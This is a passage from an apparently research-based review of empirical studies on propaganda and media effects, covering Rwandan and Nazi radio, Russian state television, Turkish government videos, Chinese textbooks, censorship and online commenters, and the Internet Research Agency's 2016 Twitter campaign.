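The main published criticism is that reception is a poor measure of listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that 34 percent of Rwandan households owned a radio, while Yanagizawa-Drott's data show only about 20 percent of the population with reception. In Zambia and Kenya, people carried radios to the fields and listened in groups, and Rwandans probably did the same. One militia member spent his mornings listening to RTLM on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

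This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 51,000, but weaker evidence that the broadcasts had no effect. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the difference between villages would shrink and the estimate would be too low. It would be too high only if the errors were larger in particular kinds of village. Danning suggests this could have happened if the shape of the land influenced both the calculated signal and whether families lived on hillsides or in valleys.

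Danning also tested whether radio reception helps predict violence in villages not used to fit the model. Given two random villages, the model correctly predicted which had more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 percent without it. But this test could easily miss a modest effect. The model leaves most of the variation between villages unexplained, so a factor that typically changes participation by 12 percent would hardly improve its predictions.

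Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no significant relation between RTLM coverage and killing. Her comparison leaves out the differences between neighbouring villages that make the original design credible. It also mixes the effect of radio with regional differences. For example, reception was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and the rebel army that ended the genocide was advancing.

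Straus (2007), in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, rejects the common belief that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. Most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed were recruited by people in their own area, and the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. The 2019 version of the paper still allows for some marginal effects and says that broadcasts set off certain attacks, especially around the capital.

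These findings are compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's. If RTLM accounted for a tenth of participation, the other nine-tenths would have happened without it. Most of its estimated effect on militias also came through neighbouring villages, so many people who joined because of it may have remembered only the man who recruited them.

### Changed beliefs or permission to kill

RTLM gave its listeners several reasons to take part in the genocide. It called Tutsi "cockroaches" and described the killing as self-defence, which may have increased hatred and fear. It also made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and it threatened Hutu who refused by treating them as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and the army did kill thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. Listeners could therefore have taken part without changing their opinion of Tutsi.

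Yanagizawa-Drott says that his data can't separate these explanations, but some of the results suggest coordination. Militia violence did not rise with reception when only a small part of a village could hear the station, but it rose sharply once a large part could. We would expect this pattern if people were more willing to join an attack when they thought many others would too. But the estimates are imprecise, and the pattern could also arise if people who all hear the same message reinforce each other's beliefs.

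Even Danning accepts that RTLM helped people who were already killing. It told them where to find particular victims and read out the number plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. But he doubts that the broadcasts made ordinary people hate and kill their neighbours.

The German evidence offers more support for the view that radio changed people's beliefs. Adena and colleagues argue that if radio had only told people they could denounce Jews without punishment, it would not have reduced denunciations anywhere. The argument is sound, but it depends on the backfire result, the finding that radio did reduce denunciations in some places. The larger effect in towns with a history of pogroms doesn't show whether radio changed beliefs or gave permission, because permission would also have had the most effect on people who already wanted to act.

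How long propaganda works depends partly on whether it changes listeners' beliefs or only makes them feel permitted to act. People who act because they have permission may stop when the government withdraws it. But the schoolchildren whom Voigtländer and Voth studied still held their views fifty years after the government fell.

### What campaigns lack

In Germany, both sides kept their opponents off the air, which no American candidate can do. Once in power, the Nazis also closed independent newspapers and prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations. They had manufacturers mass-produce a cheap radio, and local party branches organised group listening. The share of households with a radio rose from 33 percent in 1934 to 65 percent in 1938.

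In Rwanda, radio was the only source of news for most people. Dozens of newspapers existed, many of them independent, but few people in the countryside could read them. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM had about half as much effect where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was only 6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. The results for literacy were similar. Educated people may have been more sceptical in general, but the pattern is also consistent with newspapers weakening the station's influence.

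Both regimes also used force. Before the March 1933 election, the Nazis arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. In Rwanda, people who refused to take part in the genocide could be killed. Force probably made the broadcasts more effective, since listeners could see that the speakers meant what they said.

But radio also held back the Nazi vote in 1930, when the government was not using terror and Germans could still read opposition newspapers and go to Nazi rallies. Control of one popular medium was apparently enough to move a national vote by several points.

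## State television and video in Russia, Ukraine and Turkey

When Russia elected a parliament in December 1999, one national television channel, NTV, was still independent of the government. NTV openly campaigned against Unity, a new party allied with Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. About three-quarters of the population could receive the channel, and among otherwise similar places, reception depended largely on chance. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared election results in places with and without NTV. They estimate that the channel reduced Unity's vote share by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined share by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

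This is a very large effect, since Unity won only about 23 percent nationwide. It is more than ten times the estimated effect of Fox News on American presidential votes. One likely reason is that Unity was only a few months old, so voters knew little about it. Another is that NTV broadcast criticism that no other national channel carried. Barone and colleagues found an effect of similar size when independent digital television arrived in Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi had controlled most television channels. The fall in turnout suggests some of the voters NTV turned against Unity stayed at home.

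NTV was partisan, so the study measures the effect of a channel that campaigns against the government when the government dominates the rest of the market. After Putin became president in 2000, the state gas monopoly Gazprom took over NTV, and the government brought the other independent channels under its control one by one. Putin once told the director of a Moscow radio station that the mass media are "an instrument, rather than an institution". If the 1999 estimate is right, silencing NTV alone added several percentage points to the ruling party's vote.

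### Russian television across the Ukrainian border

An average effect like NTV's can hide large differences between voters. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, looked for such differences in eastern Ukraine, where analogue television signals from Russia reached some towns and villages near the border but terrain blocked them from neighbouring ones. They studied the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. By then President Yanukovych had abandoned office, Russia had annexed Crimea, and a Russian-backed separatist conflict was beginning. Russian channels gave viewers the Russian government's version of these events.

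Access to Russian television substantially raised the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. It had the most effect on people who already leaned towards Russia, measured by past support for pro-Russian candidates. Voters who leaned towards the West either did not respond or moved further away from Russia. The average effect favoured pro-Russian politicians because the border region had long voted for them. In western Ukraine, the same programmes might have reduced their vote.

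Nazi radio likewise had more effect in towns with a history of antisemitism, but in Germany and Rwanda it is hard to tell whether people acted because they believed the broadcasts, because they were afraid, or because they felt they had permission. The Ukrainian case is clearer because these voters cast secret ballots in a country that Moscow did not govern, so most had little reason to vote as Russian television suggested unless they agreed with it. Peisakhin and Rozenas also surveyed individual voters and found that the broadcasts had changed attitudes rather than merely bringing people who were already pro-Russian to the polls.

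Russian television had presumably crossed the border for years before 2014, so it may have caused some of the earlier pro-Russian votes. The "predisposed" voters would then include people it had already persuaded, and long exposure would be more powerful than the study suggests.

The researchers conclude that a biased channel can deepen the divisions in an already polarised society. Whether this helps a ruler who broadcasts to his own population depends on which side is larger.

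### Telling supporters what they already believe

A ruler whom most people already support may have little need to win over others. *How Propaganda Works* (Shirikov, 2022) argues that such a ruler does better with "affirmation propaganda", which tells supporters what they already believe. The news praises the country, acknowledges its grievances and confirms viewers' opinions. Viewers conclude that the channel is on their side, so they trust it and distrust its critics. When something goes wrong, the government can use that trust to persuade them to accept its explanation.

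Shirikov tested parts of this theory in three Russian surveys in 2019 and 2020. The largest was an online quiz in which more than 22,000 people tried to tell real news from fake. He randomly varied whether people saw a given story with a state broadcaster's logo or an independent outlet's. In *Propaganda That Sells*, a post on the Journal of Politics blog, he reports that Putin's supporters consistently found stories more believable with the state logo, even when the stories were false.

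The advantage disappeared when the story was critical of the government. When a report from an independent outlet was attributed to state television, Putin's supporters trusted it no more than they trusted the independents. A state channel that tried to win over sceptics with more balanced reporting could therefore lose some of its main audience's trust.

Putin's supporters also knew that state television was biased. Most of the people Shirikov surveyed agreed that the main state outlets were not independent or neutral, yet most still considered their reporting accurate and complete. This counts against the common idea that propaganda works because people fail to recognise it. It also suggests that independent media do little to counter state television, since they appeal mostly to people who already dislike the government.

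The surveys show that supporters trust outlets that agree with them, as the first half of the theory predicts. They do not show the second half, that this trust keeps supporters loyal when the news is bad. They also do not show how people became supporters. Shirikov finds that trust in state media comes mainly from people who approve of Putin, but years of watching state television may have helped to produce that approval.

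The theory is also meant for rulers who already have a large base and whose opponents hold very different views. Putin's allies did not yet have such a base in 1999, which may be why one channel could take so many votes from them. Shirikov also found affirmation less effective with Putin's moderate supporters than with his strong ones.

Researchers could easily miss affirmation in an ordinary persuasion experiment. Showing loyal viewers one more favourable report will hardly change their opinions, which were favourable already. To measure the programmes' effect, researchers would have to have viewers stop watching them for a while, as Broockman and Kalla did when they paid Fox viewers to watch CNN.

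### Displays of power in Turkey

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey has a less secure majority. Groups aligned with the government control more than 90 percent of the mainstream media, but opposition parties compete in elections and win many votes. *The Effects of Government Propaganda in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* reports two survey experiments, with 6,286 people in total, on how Erdoğan's supporters and opponents react to videos that display the state's power.

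The researchers ran the first survey in late 2022, during a politically quiet period, and the second in April and May 2023, at the height of an election campaign. They published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Participants first said how likely they were to vote for Erdoğan, and the researchers classified those who thought it unlikely as opponents. Each participant then watched either a three-minute government video or a slideshow of nature scenes.

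One video celebrates the nation's unity against its enemies, from Gallipoli in the First World War to the failed coup of July 2016. The researchers added another in the second survey, about the battle of Manzikert in 1071 and the founder of the Ottoman Empire. Neither video contains much argument for any policy.

Supporters who saw a government video felt a stronger sense of belonging to society, by about 0.4 SD. Opponents became angrier, by 0.45 to 0.50 SD, and more anxious, by 0.21 to 0.47 SD. These are large effects for a three-minute video. Opponents' sense of belonging rose too, by 0.31 SD in the first survey, perhaps because many of them also take pride in Turkish history, which the videos celebrated.

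In the first survey, the video also lowered opponents' stated willingness to join an anti-government protest by 0.22 SD and to criticise the government on social media by 0.11 SD. Supporters became 0.16 SD more willing to post in the government's favour. During the 2023 campaign, the effects on opponents' willingness to protest or post were smaller and not statistically significant, though the videos still made opponents angry and anxious.

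The researchers suggest that opponents were harder to deter once they could see crowds supporting the opposition. This would fit Kuran's view that discontented people stay quiet partly because they think they are alone. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to take part in a quiet month or during a campaign, and the second sample was younger. Participants had also probably seen many similar videos by then, although that would not easily explain why their emotions remained so strong.

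The first result also warrants caution. The researchers had not predicted whether the videos would make opponents more or less willing to protest overall, because they expected anxiety to discourage protest and anger to encourage it. They also measured what people said immediately after watching, not whether anyone later protested.

A more serious problem is that half of the opponents who watched the video in the first survey thought the government was running the survey, compared with 16 percent of those who watched the slideshow. Some may have hidden their willingness to protest instead of losing it. The results were similar among people who did and did not suspect the government. A list experiment also gave no sign that opponents were hiding an intention to protest, but the researchers ran it only in the second survey, where the videos had no clear effect on protest.

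If the deterrence is real, it supports the signalling account of propaganda, since the videos discouraged opponents without converting them. But the same videos also made opponents angrier. The researchers estimate that anger alone increased opponents' willingness to protest by 2 to 3 percent, though this estimate depends on strong assumptions about how the emotions affect behaviour. A regime that relies on such displays may quiet its opponents while giving them more reason to act when they see a chance.

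### When Russians hear the other side

By 2016 TV Rain was Russia's only independent television channel. It reported on corruption and other subjects that state channels avoided. Cable companies had dropped it in 2014 under government pressure, and its audience had fallen from millions to about 40,000 people watching online, mostly behind a paywall. For *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (2022), Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues gave Russians a free month of access three weeks before the 2016 parliamentary election.

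In their first experiment, they randomly chose 15 of 42 medium-sized cities and advertised the offer there on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. On average, the offer had no significant effect on the vote for United Russia, the ruling party. Turnout and the party's vote both rose in districts that had strongly supported it in 2011, while its vote fell slightly in other districts.

In the second experiment, they interviewed 1,211 people by telephone before and after the election and gave a random subset free access codes. Among people who got news from social media, the offer made United Russia's supporters more likely to turn out and vote for the party, and everyone else less likely to. Among people who relied on traditional media, the offer reduced voting for United Russia whatever they had planned to do, which was closer to how voters behaved in 1999.

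The difference from NTV is not surprising, because most households could receive NTV as an ordinary channel, whereas people had to accept an offer to watch TV Rain and had it for only a few weeks. United Russia was also a familiar party by 2016, while Unity had been new. The experiments are therefore little evidence of what would happen if an independent channel came back to every Russian television.

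Another way to weaken propaganda is to get people to watch it more carefully. *Still Watching, Less Persuaded* reports an experiment in which 1,176 Russians analysed television news over four weeks. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of researchers who study the region, Anton Shirikov and Georgiy Syunyaev describe what appears to be the same experiment, which they ran in the autumn of 2023. They asked participants to count how often news reports showed Russia, its officials and other countries in a good or bad light. They avoided telling participants that state television was biased, because Russians might have taken this as Western interference.

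One group analysed Rossiya-1, the main state channel, alongside Kultura, a channel about the arts. Another compared Rossiya-1 with RTVI, a more balanced private channel. A control group watched only Kultura. Two weeks after the last task, both groups that had studied Rossiya-1 supported the regime less than the control group did and worried more about the war in Ukraine. Shirikov and Syunyaev call the differences "not dramatic but tangible".

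Participants noticed that Rossiya-1 favoured the government, but they trusted it no less and did not stop watching it. Between 77 and 78 percent of those who had analysed it said they watched it for news, compared with 72 percent of the control group. *Puncturing the Propaganda Bubble*, an earlier version of the paper, reports no change in viewing. Comparing the channels increased interest in RTVI. Of those who had analysed both, 23 percent named RTVI as a news source, compared with 9 percent in the other groups.

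These changes occurred mainly among people who already had doubts about the regime. Putin's supporters also noticed the bias, but they didn't change their viewing habits or political views. This fits Shirikov's earlier finding that supporters know about the bias and don't mind it. The experiment suggests that state television works on sceptics partly because they don't watch it closely. Unlike most campaigners, a state broadcaster may therefore benefit when viewers pay little attention.

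Participants in that study had agreed to spend several hours on the news, so reaching them was easier than it is for volunteers to reach ordinary Russians from abroad. For *Countering Authoritarian Censorship via Grassroots Communication Campaigns*, Minson, Erlich and colleagues (2026) worked with Mail2Ru, a citizens' initiative that emails Russians about the war. They invited behavioural scientists to write messages persuading people to watch an uncensored video about the invasion, then randomly assigned about 260,000 recipients to one of eleven such messages or two control versions.

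Most of the experts' messages did no better than the controls. The best one nearly doubled engagement with the video, and it worked again in a second experiment six months later. A follow-up study gave some early evidence that messages work best when they are respectful of the recipient's opposing views. Experts were poor at predicting what would work, as they were with American campaign advertisements.

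These experiments measured whether people engaged with a video, not whether it changed their minds about the war. Since emails are cheap, even a message that gets few recipients to click can bring uncensored news to many people. But if most of those who click already distrust the Kremlin, the campaign may do more to inform them than to win over Kremlin supporters.

### A shrinking television audience

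State television now reaches fewer Russians than it did when researchers ran most of these studies. The analysis website Re: Russia has compiled surveys by the pollster FOM on where Russians get their news and which sources they trust.

| Share of Russians who | Mid-2010s | Early 2020s | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| often get news from television | 87% | 63–65% | 47% |
| trust television more than other sources | over 55% | 40–43% | 31% |
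| never watch television or have no set at home | 6–7% | 14% | 33% |

The decline is much greater among the young. In March 2026, only 16 percent of people aged 18 to 30 called television their main source of information, while 82 percent of people over 60 watched it regularly. Surveys by the Levada Centre, another pollster, show a slower decline. In 2025, 60 percent still named television as a main source.

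Re: Russia attributes much of the recent fall to a long war without a convincing victory. This is plausible because trust held fairly steady until early 2024 and then dropped quickly, but television was already losing viewers to the internet well before the invasion. Fear is unlikely to explain the fall, because frightened people would be more likely to exaggerate their trust in state television than to deny it.

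If the war is responsible, a government cannot rely indefinitely on its viewers' trust to explain away bad news. But people who stop trusting television do not necessarily turn to its critics. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the share of Russians who said they trusted no source of information rose from about 22 to 32 percent. Such distrust may make some of them harder to mobilise for the war, but it may also make them slow to join an opposition.

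## Schoolbooks, state media and censorship in China

The Chinese Communist Party can also reach people who would rather not listen, while Russia's government depends on people choosing to watch its television channels. In China, every high school student has to learn from the Party's textbooks, many public employees have to study its messages, and the Great Firewall blocks many foreign news sites. Researchers have mostly studied these methods one at a time, and the methods seem to have different effects.

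### A new politics textbook

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of China's provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks, which the government openly intended to shape opinion. One of the writers called the work "an act at the state level" and expected it to influence a whole generation. The new books presented China as a distinct kind of democracy whose officials follow the law, and they encouraged doubts about unrestrained markets. They used the word "election" 120 times, up from twice in the old ones.

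*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the timing of the reform to measure its effects. Provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years, and only for students just starting high school. In a province that switched in 2008, students who had started in 2007 used the old books for all three years, while those who started in 2008 used the new ones. The study measured the difference in opinions between two such groups, then subtracted the difference between the same two year groups in provinces where both had used the same books. This removes lasting differences between provinces and any nationwide change in opinion from one year group to the next.

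They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, up to four years after the students had left school. Those who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 SD. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the students had not become more trusting overall.

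The government also wanted students to have a stronger national identity and to care more about the environment, but the books had no clear effect on identity, and students' views on the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction. Students were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but their political activity did not change, perhaps because undergraduates in Beijing have few chances to be politically active.

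Cantoni and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate for each question on which opinion moved the way the government wanted. The median rate was 8 percent, and more than a quarter of the rates were above 20 percent. They note that these rates are large compared with estimates for Fox News. However, the Fox estimates measure changes in votes, which are probably harder to change than survey answers. The study also compares one official textbook with another, so it can't show the effect of political education as a whole, which could be much larger.

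Several results suggest that students hadn't just learned which answers were correct. About 65 percent rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale, and more students gave the police a 2 than a 5. Students who disliked taking risks, who should have been the most careful, responded to the books in much the same way as the rest. The researchers also avoided taboo subjects, such as multi-party elections and opinions of the Party itself. This made it safer to answer honestly, but nobody knows whether the books changed students' views on those subjects.

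Fewer than a fifth of the invited students took the survey, so the researchers later questioned 347 of those who had not in their dormitories. The results on trust in officials were similar, but those on scepticism about unrestrained democracy were quite different, so the finding about trust is more reliable.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Every evening at seven, Chinese state television broadcasts *Xinwen Lianbo*, a news programme that many viewers dislike and mock. In 2015 the political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed the signalling account of propaganda, in which such broadcasts deter resistance by showing how strong the state is.

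Huang's first evidence came from students taking compulsory political courses at a Chinese university. Those with more exposure to the courses were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to believe that the regime was good at maintaining control and less willing to take part in dissent. These are correlations, and the courses may not have caused them, because students who paid more attention may already have differed from the others.

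The students in the textbook study became more favourable to the government. This result may differ from Huang's because the study compared new textbooks with old ones, whereas Huang compared students with more and less exposure to the same kind of course. School pupils may also be easier to influence than undergraduates, and they have to learn the material for exams.

*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang 2018) tested the theory with an experiment in April 2016 that randomly assigned 598 Chinese internet users to see one of three pieces of hard propaganda or none. The first was a gushing poem about Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency, with a photograph from Xi's tour of state media. The second was an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. The third reported that 95 percent of overseas viewers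 were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which people in China had widely ridiculed.

On average, the propaganda lowered people's willingness to join a protest by 7 points on a 100-point scale. It also made their answers to five questions about China and its government, including whether they would like to move abroad, about 4 points less favourable. The poem and the editorial had the clearest effects on these answers. The gala report had little effect on them, though it may have reduced willingness to protest.

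Fear of the survey can't easily explain both results, because frightened people would have praised the government more, not less. But admitting a willingness to protest is more dangerous than complaining about the state of the country, so some participants may have complained honestly but hidden their willingness to protest. The control group should also have read a neutral article about politics, since any political reading might have reminded people of the risks. Huang did not ask participants how strong they thought the state was, so the experiment supports the signalling account only indirectly.

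The effect may partly depend on how people expect others to react to propaganda. Huang later found that Chinese internet users believe propaganda influences other people more than themselves. They also expect it to make others less willing to protest, and that expectation makes them less willing to protest too. A government could therefore deter a protest even if everyone thought its messages had no influence on them.

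Huang concludes that hard propaganda protects a regime in the short term while eroding its legitimacy. This is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment measured opinions right after people had read one message, so it can't show the cumulative effect of years of such messages.

### Soft propaganda

Soft propaganda puts the message inside entertainment or an appealing story. Mattingly and Yao (*How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, 2022) showed Chinese participants popular nationalist videos, many of them about foreign violations of China's sovereignty. The videos made viewers more hostile to foreigners, and the effect was still there five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. But the videos did not improve viewers' opinion of their government's performance.

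The state has greatly increased its use of such methods online. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) analysed seven million posts from 96 state media and government accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. In 2009, no more than 5 percent of posts were soft propaganda. By 2023, about 21 percent were "positive energy" stories, the official name for uplifting content about heroism, economic success and social harmony.

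Zhang and Liu then ran two experiments with more than 8,000 people. They first offered participants a choice of headlines. In one version, 49 percent chose a serious story about the end of poverty in China's poorest counties, while 24 percent chose a livelier story on the same theme. Adding light entertainment did not attract readers who would otherwise have read nothing. Next, they assigned everyone an article at random. Neither the serious nor the lively articles made people feel closer to the government or more tolerant of its mistakes.

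The headline result may be due more to one particular headline than to soft propaganda in general. The serious headline announced that all 832 poor counties had escaped poverty. The lively one exclaimed that a helicopter had built a road for a year, which gives readers little idea of the story's subject. But Zhang and Liu found similar results on other topics.

They also estimated what would happen if a state outlet replaced serious coverage of the Winter Olympics with lighter material and readers were free to leave. Feelings towards the United States would be 41 out of 100 instead of 34, the opposite of what the government wanted. They attribute this to losing readers whom serious propaganda would have persuaded. But if the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for the 7-point difference is about 8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Since January 2026, the Harvard-Yenching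 Institute, which hosted this working paper, has listed it as removed, without giving a reason.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mattingly and Yao used emotional videos and mainly changed feelings about foreign countries, while Zhang and Liu used short articles and mostly asked about feelings towards the government. Neither found that soft propaganda made people think better of their rulers. *Soft propaganda* (Lu, 2026) also distinguishes pure entertainment, which builds an audience for state media, from political messages in an entertaining form. A cheerful story about a park may bring readers back without changing their opinions, and an experiment with a single article would miss that effect.

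Propaganda also doesn't need to be entertaining to persuade. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made videos that closely resembled state television news. Viewers moved towards the policies the videos promoted, and the change was still detectable up to 48 hours later. It may matter more that people don't recognise the speaker as a propagandist. He Huang, Fangfei Wang and Li Shao (2018), in *How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media*, found that popular commentators influenced the policy views of internet users in Beijing only when the users did not think the commentators were part of a propaganda campaign.

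### Compulsory study

In 2019 the Party's propaganda department launched Xuexi Qiangguo, an app whose name means roughly "study to make the country strong" and is also a pun on Xi's name. Users earn points by reading articles, watching videos and taking quizzes on Xi's speeches and Party policy. Many Party branches, schools and government offices set daily targets and compared their members' scores. Some users wrote software to collect the points for them.

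Such an app reaches people who would otherwise avoid propaganda, but they might resent a message more if they are forced to see it. *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China* (Shen, 2025) tested this in six online experiments between 2019 and 2021, each with about 800 people.

Shen randomly divided participants into three groups. The first had to read a propaganda article and the second had to read an ordinary one. The third could choose between them. Because the groups were random, each should contain about the same share of people who would choose propaganda, and the third group reveals how large that share is. The effects on willing and unwilling readers are then:

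effect on willing readers = (Y_choice − Y_ordinary) / a

effect on unwilling readers = (Y_propaganda − Y_choice) / (1 − a)

Here Y is each group's average support for the regime after reading, and a is the share who chose propaganda. The choice group differs from the second group only in that willing readers got the propaganda, so any gap in support between the two comes from those readers. The propaganda group differs from the choice group only in that unwilling readers got it too.

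Across all six experiments, propaganda raised an index of support for the regime by 0.17 on average, but by 0.46 among unwilling readers and almost not at all among willing ones. Unwilling readers also rated the issue as more important and easier to understand afterward, and Shen suggests that they had persuaded themselves the reading was worthwhile. But willing readers were more interested in politics and followed the news more, so they had probably heard the message already, as well-informed American voters have by October. This may explain the difference more simply.

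This contradicts Zhang and Liu, who conclude that serious propaganda persuades mainly the people who choose to read it. Shen's evidence is stronger, because the same pattern appeared in all six experiments, which used different articles. But those experiments tested the effect of making someone read one article in a survey. An employee who has to collect points every day may stop paying attention, and one who uses software to collect them doesn't read the articles at all.

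### Changing the subject

Many people in China used to believe that the government paid commenters 50 cents a post to argue with its critics online. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts examined this claim in 2017, using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained almost 44,000 social media posts by government employees posing as ordinary citizens.

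Most of the posts praised China, the Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and hardly any argued with anyone. They came in bursts, often when the government had reason to fear protests. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to distract people and change the subject. This tactic makes sense because replying to a complaint draws attention to it. The researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, though they extrapolated from a single district.

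The study describes what the government did and infers its purpose from the content and timing. It does not measure whether anyone was distracted. Talgatova (2026), a review of how autocracies control information, argues that flooding people with material can also silence them, if they stop trusting anything they read and stop paying attention. That might satisfy a government that wants people to acquiesce more than it wants them to believe what it says.

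### Why people don't climb the firewall

Chinese censors allow much criticism of the government but delete posts that might lead to collective action. They also block many foreign sites, although people can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a user is connecting to. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who had both worked on the textbook study, gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet through a VPN.

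Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never activated the tool, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news sites. For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read uncensored foreign news by offering small prizes in quizzes about it. These students kept reading such news after the quizzes ended. They learned about events that the government censors, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. A little of this knowledge spread to their roommates.

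Roberts's *Censored* (2018) explains why such a leaky system can work. Much censorship works through friction, her term for making information slower, more expensive or harder to find. Most people are only mildly curious about politics, so a small inconvenience is enough to make them turn to something else, and they may not even notice it. A frightening ban would be more likely to make them curious.

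Friction can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and Yang had removed most of it and the students still did not read the news. The students apparently did not expect to find anything worth knowing. Years of censorship may have produced this lack of interest. If so, the firewall continues to keep people from reading the news for some time after they have a way through it.

Censorship is weaker when people suddenly have a strong reason to get around it. The Chinese government blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users got a VPN to keep using Instagram. The VPN also gave them access to Facebook and Twitter, which China had blocked for years.

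### When the government reverses itself

For almost three years, state media told the Chinese public that strict lockdowns were the best response to COVID-19. After nationwide protests in November 2022, the government abandoned nearly all the restrictions, and state media began to argue for reopening. For *Twisted tongue*, Yang and Zhu (2025) ran an experiment with 3,314 people that December, while both messages were fresh in their minds.

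Participants read genuine reports from the state news agency. Some read a report in favour of reopening, which either cited medical experts (the soft version) or used commands and slogans (the hard version). Others first read a November report defending lockdowns in the same style, then the reopening report. A control group read about the Moon, Mars and Jupiter appearing together in the sky.

Participants who read only the reopening reports became about 0.2 points more favourable to reopening on a seven-point scale. None of the reports improved participants' opinion of how the government had handled the pandemic, and those who read two contradictory soft reports rated its performance 0.16 points lower than the control group did. Expert arguments are presumably harder to reverse than slogans, because the second set of experts makes the first look wrong.

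The contradictory hard reports reduced willingness to protest against a local lockdown by 0.23 points, perhaps because only a very secure government can contradict itself so openly. The hard reopening report alone had no clear effect on willingness to protest, but it created a different problem for the government by making people more likely to think that the state would regard such a protest as rightful. Protesters could now claim to be defending Beijing's policy against local officials who had not yet adopted it.

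Yang and Zhu compared each group only with the control group, so they have not shown that contradiction itself caused the harm. The effects are also small, and because they tested four kinds of message on four outcomes, one or two might be due to chance. Still, they had predicted the main results. They are also right that most experiments on propaganda take place in calm periods, when governments need it least.

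### Pooling the experiments

Researchers presented two analyses in April 2026 that combine many such experiments. One pools 36 studies of Chinese propaganda. The other, *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, reanalyses experiments on authoritarian propaganda more broadly. It finds that propaganda improves people's opinion of a regime's performance and changes their policy views, with similar effects across a wide range of audiences and contexts. The conference summaries don't give the size of the effects.

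The conclusion about policy views fits most of the Chinese evidence. The one about performance is more surprising, because neither the nationalist videos nor the COVID reports improved opinions of the government, and the poem about Xi worsened them. The average effect across studies can be positive even if crude messages backfire, so a regime that chooses its messages badly will do worse than that average.

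*The consequences of political persuasion in Greater China*, a dissertation, finds that persuasion works better on people who are already friendly to the regime or whose families benefit from its patronage, and sometimes backfires on others. Pan and colleagues found no difference by predisposition, but both findings could be right for the settings studied. Survey experiments can't show how audiences differ in what they choose to read or watch.

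Experiments that test a single message may also understate the effect of earlier propaganda. In *Framing Foreign Aid*, Chinese participants strongly supported their country's foreign aid, and reading the state media's arguments for it had no effect on average. The researchers think this was because people had already heard those arguments for years. If so, the experiment didn't measure the support that earlier propaganda had built.

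Interpreting the answers is harder. Someone who agrees with a state news report after reading it may have changed their mind, or may have learned which answer is now safe. Yang and Zhu also raise the possibility that people already wanted to reopen and felt free to say so once the government had. They argue that the distinction matters less than it seems, because a government that can make people lie in public can stay in power without convincing them.

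That is true of compliance, but not of sincere support, which should survive when the government is weak or nobody is watching. The best evidence of sincere change comes from studies where the results differ from what we would expect if people answered out of fear, or where the effect lasted. Years later, students who had used the new textbooks still trusted officials more, yet they freely gave the police low marks. Pooling many experiments can't replace such evidence. It averages out errors that vary between studies, but if people in all of them lean towards the official answer after reading an official message, the average will too.

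## Covert online campaigns before and after language models

The Chinese officials who post online as ordinary citizens are trying to influence people in their own country. Most research on covert online campaigns is about attempts by one country to influence people in another. The best-studied of these campaigns was run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, which ran social media accounts posing as Americans before the 2016 US presidential election.

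### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied who received the agency's posts and whether their opinions changed. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016, in late October and after the election. The researchers also collected eight months of posts from the accounts these people followed, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as the agency's.

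About 32 million Americans probably had at least one IRA post in their feeds, but 1 percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already supported its preferred candidate, Donald Trump. In the last month, the average feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

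Exposure was not measurably related to changes in people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. The best estimate of the posts' effect on Trump's vote among these users is −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

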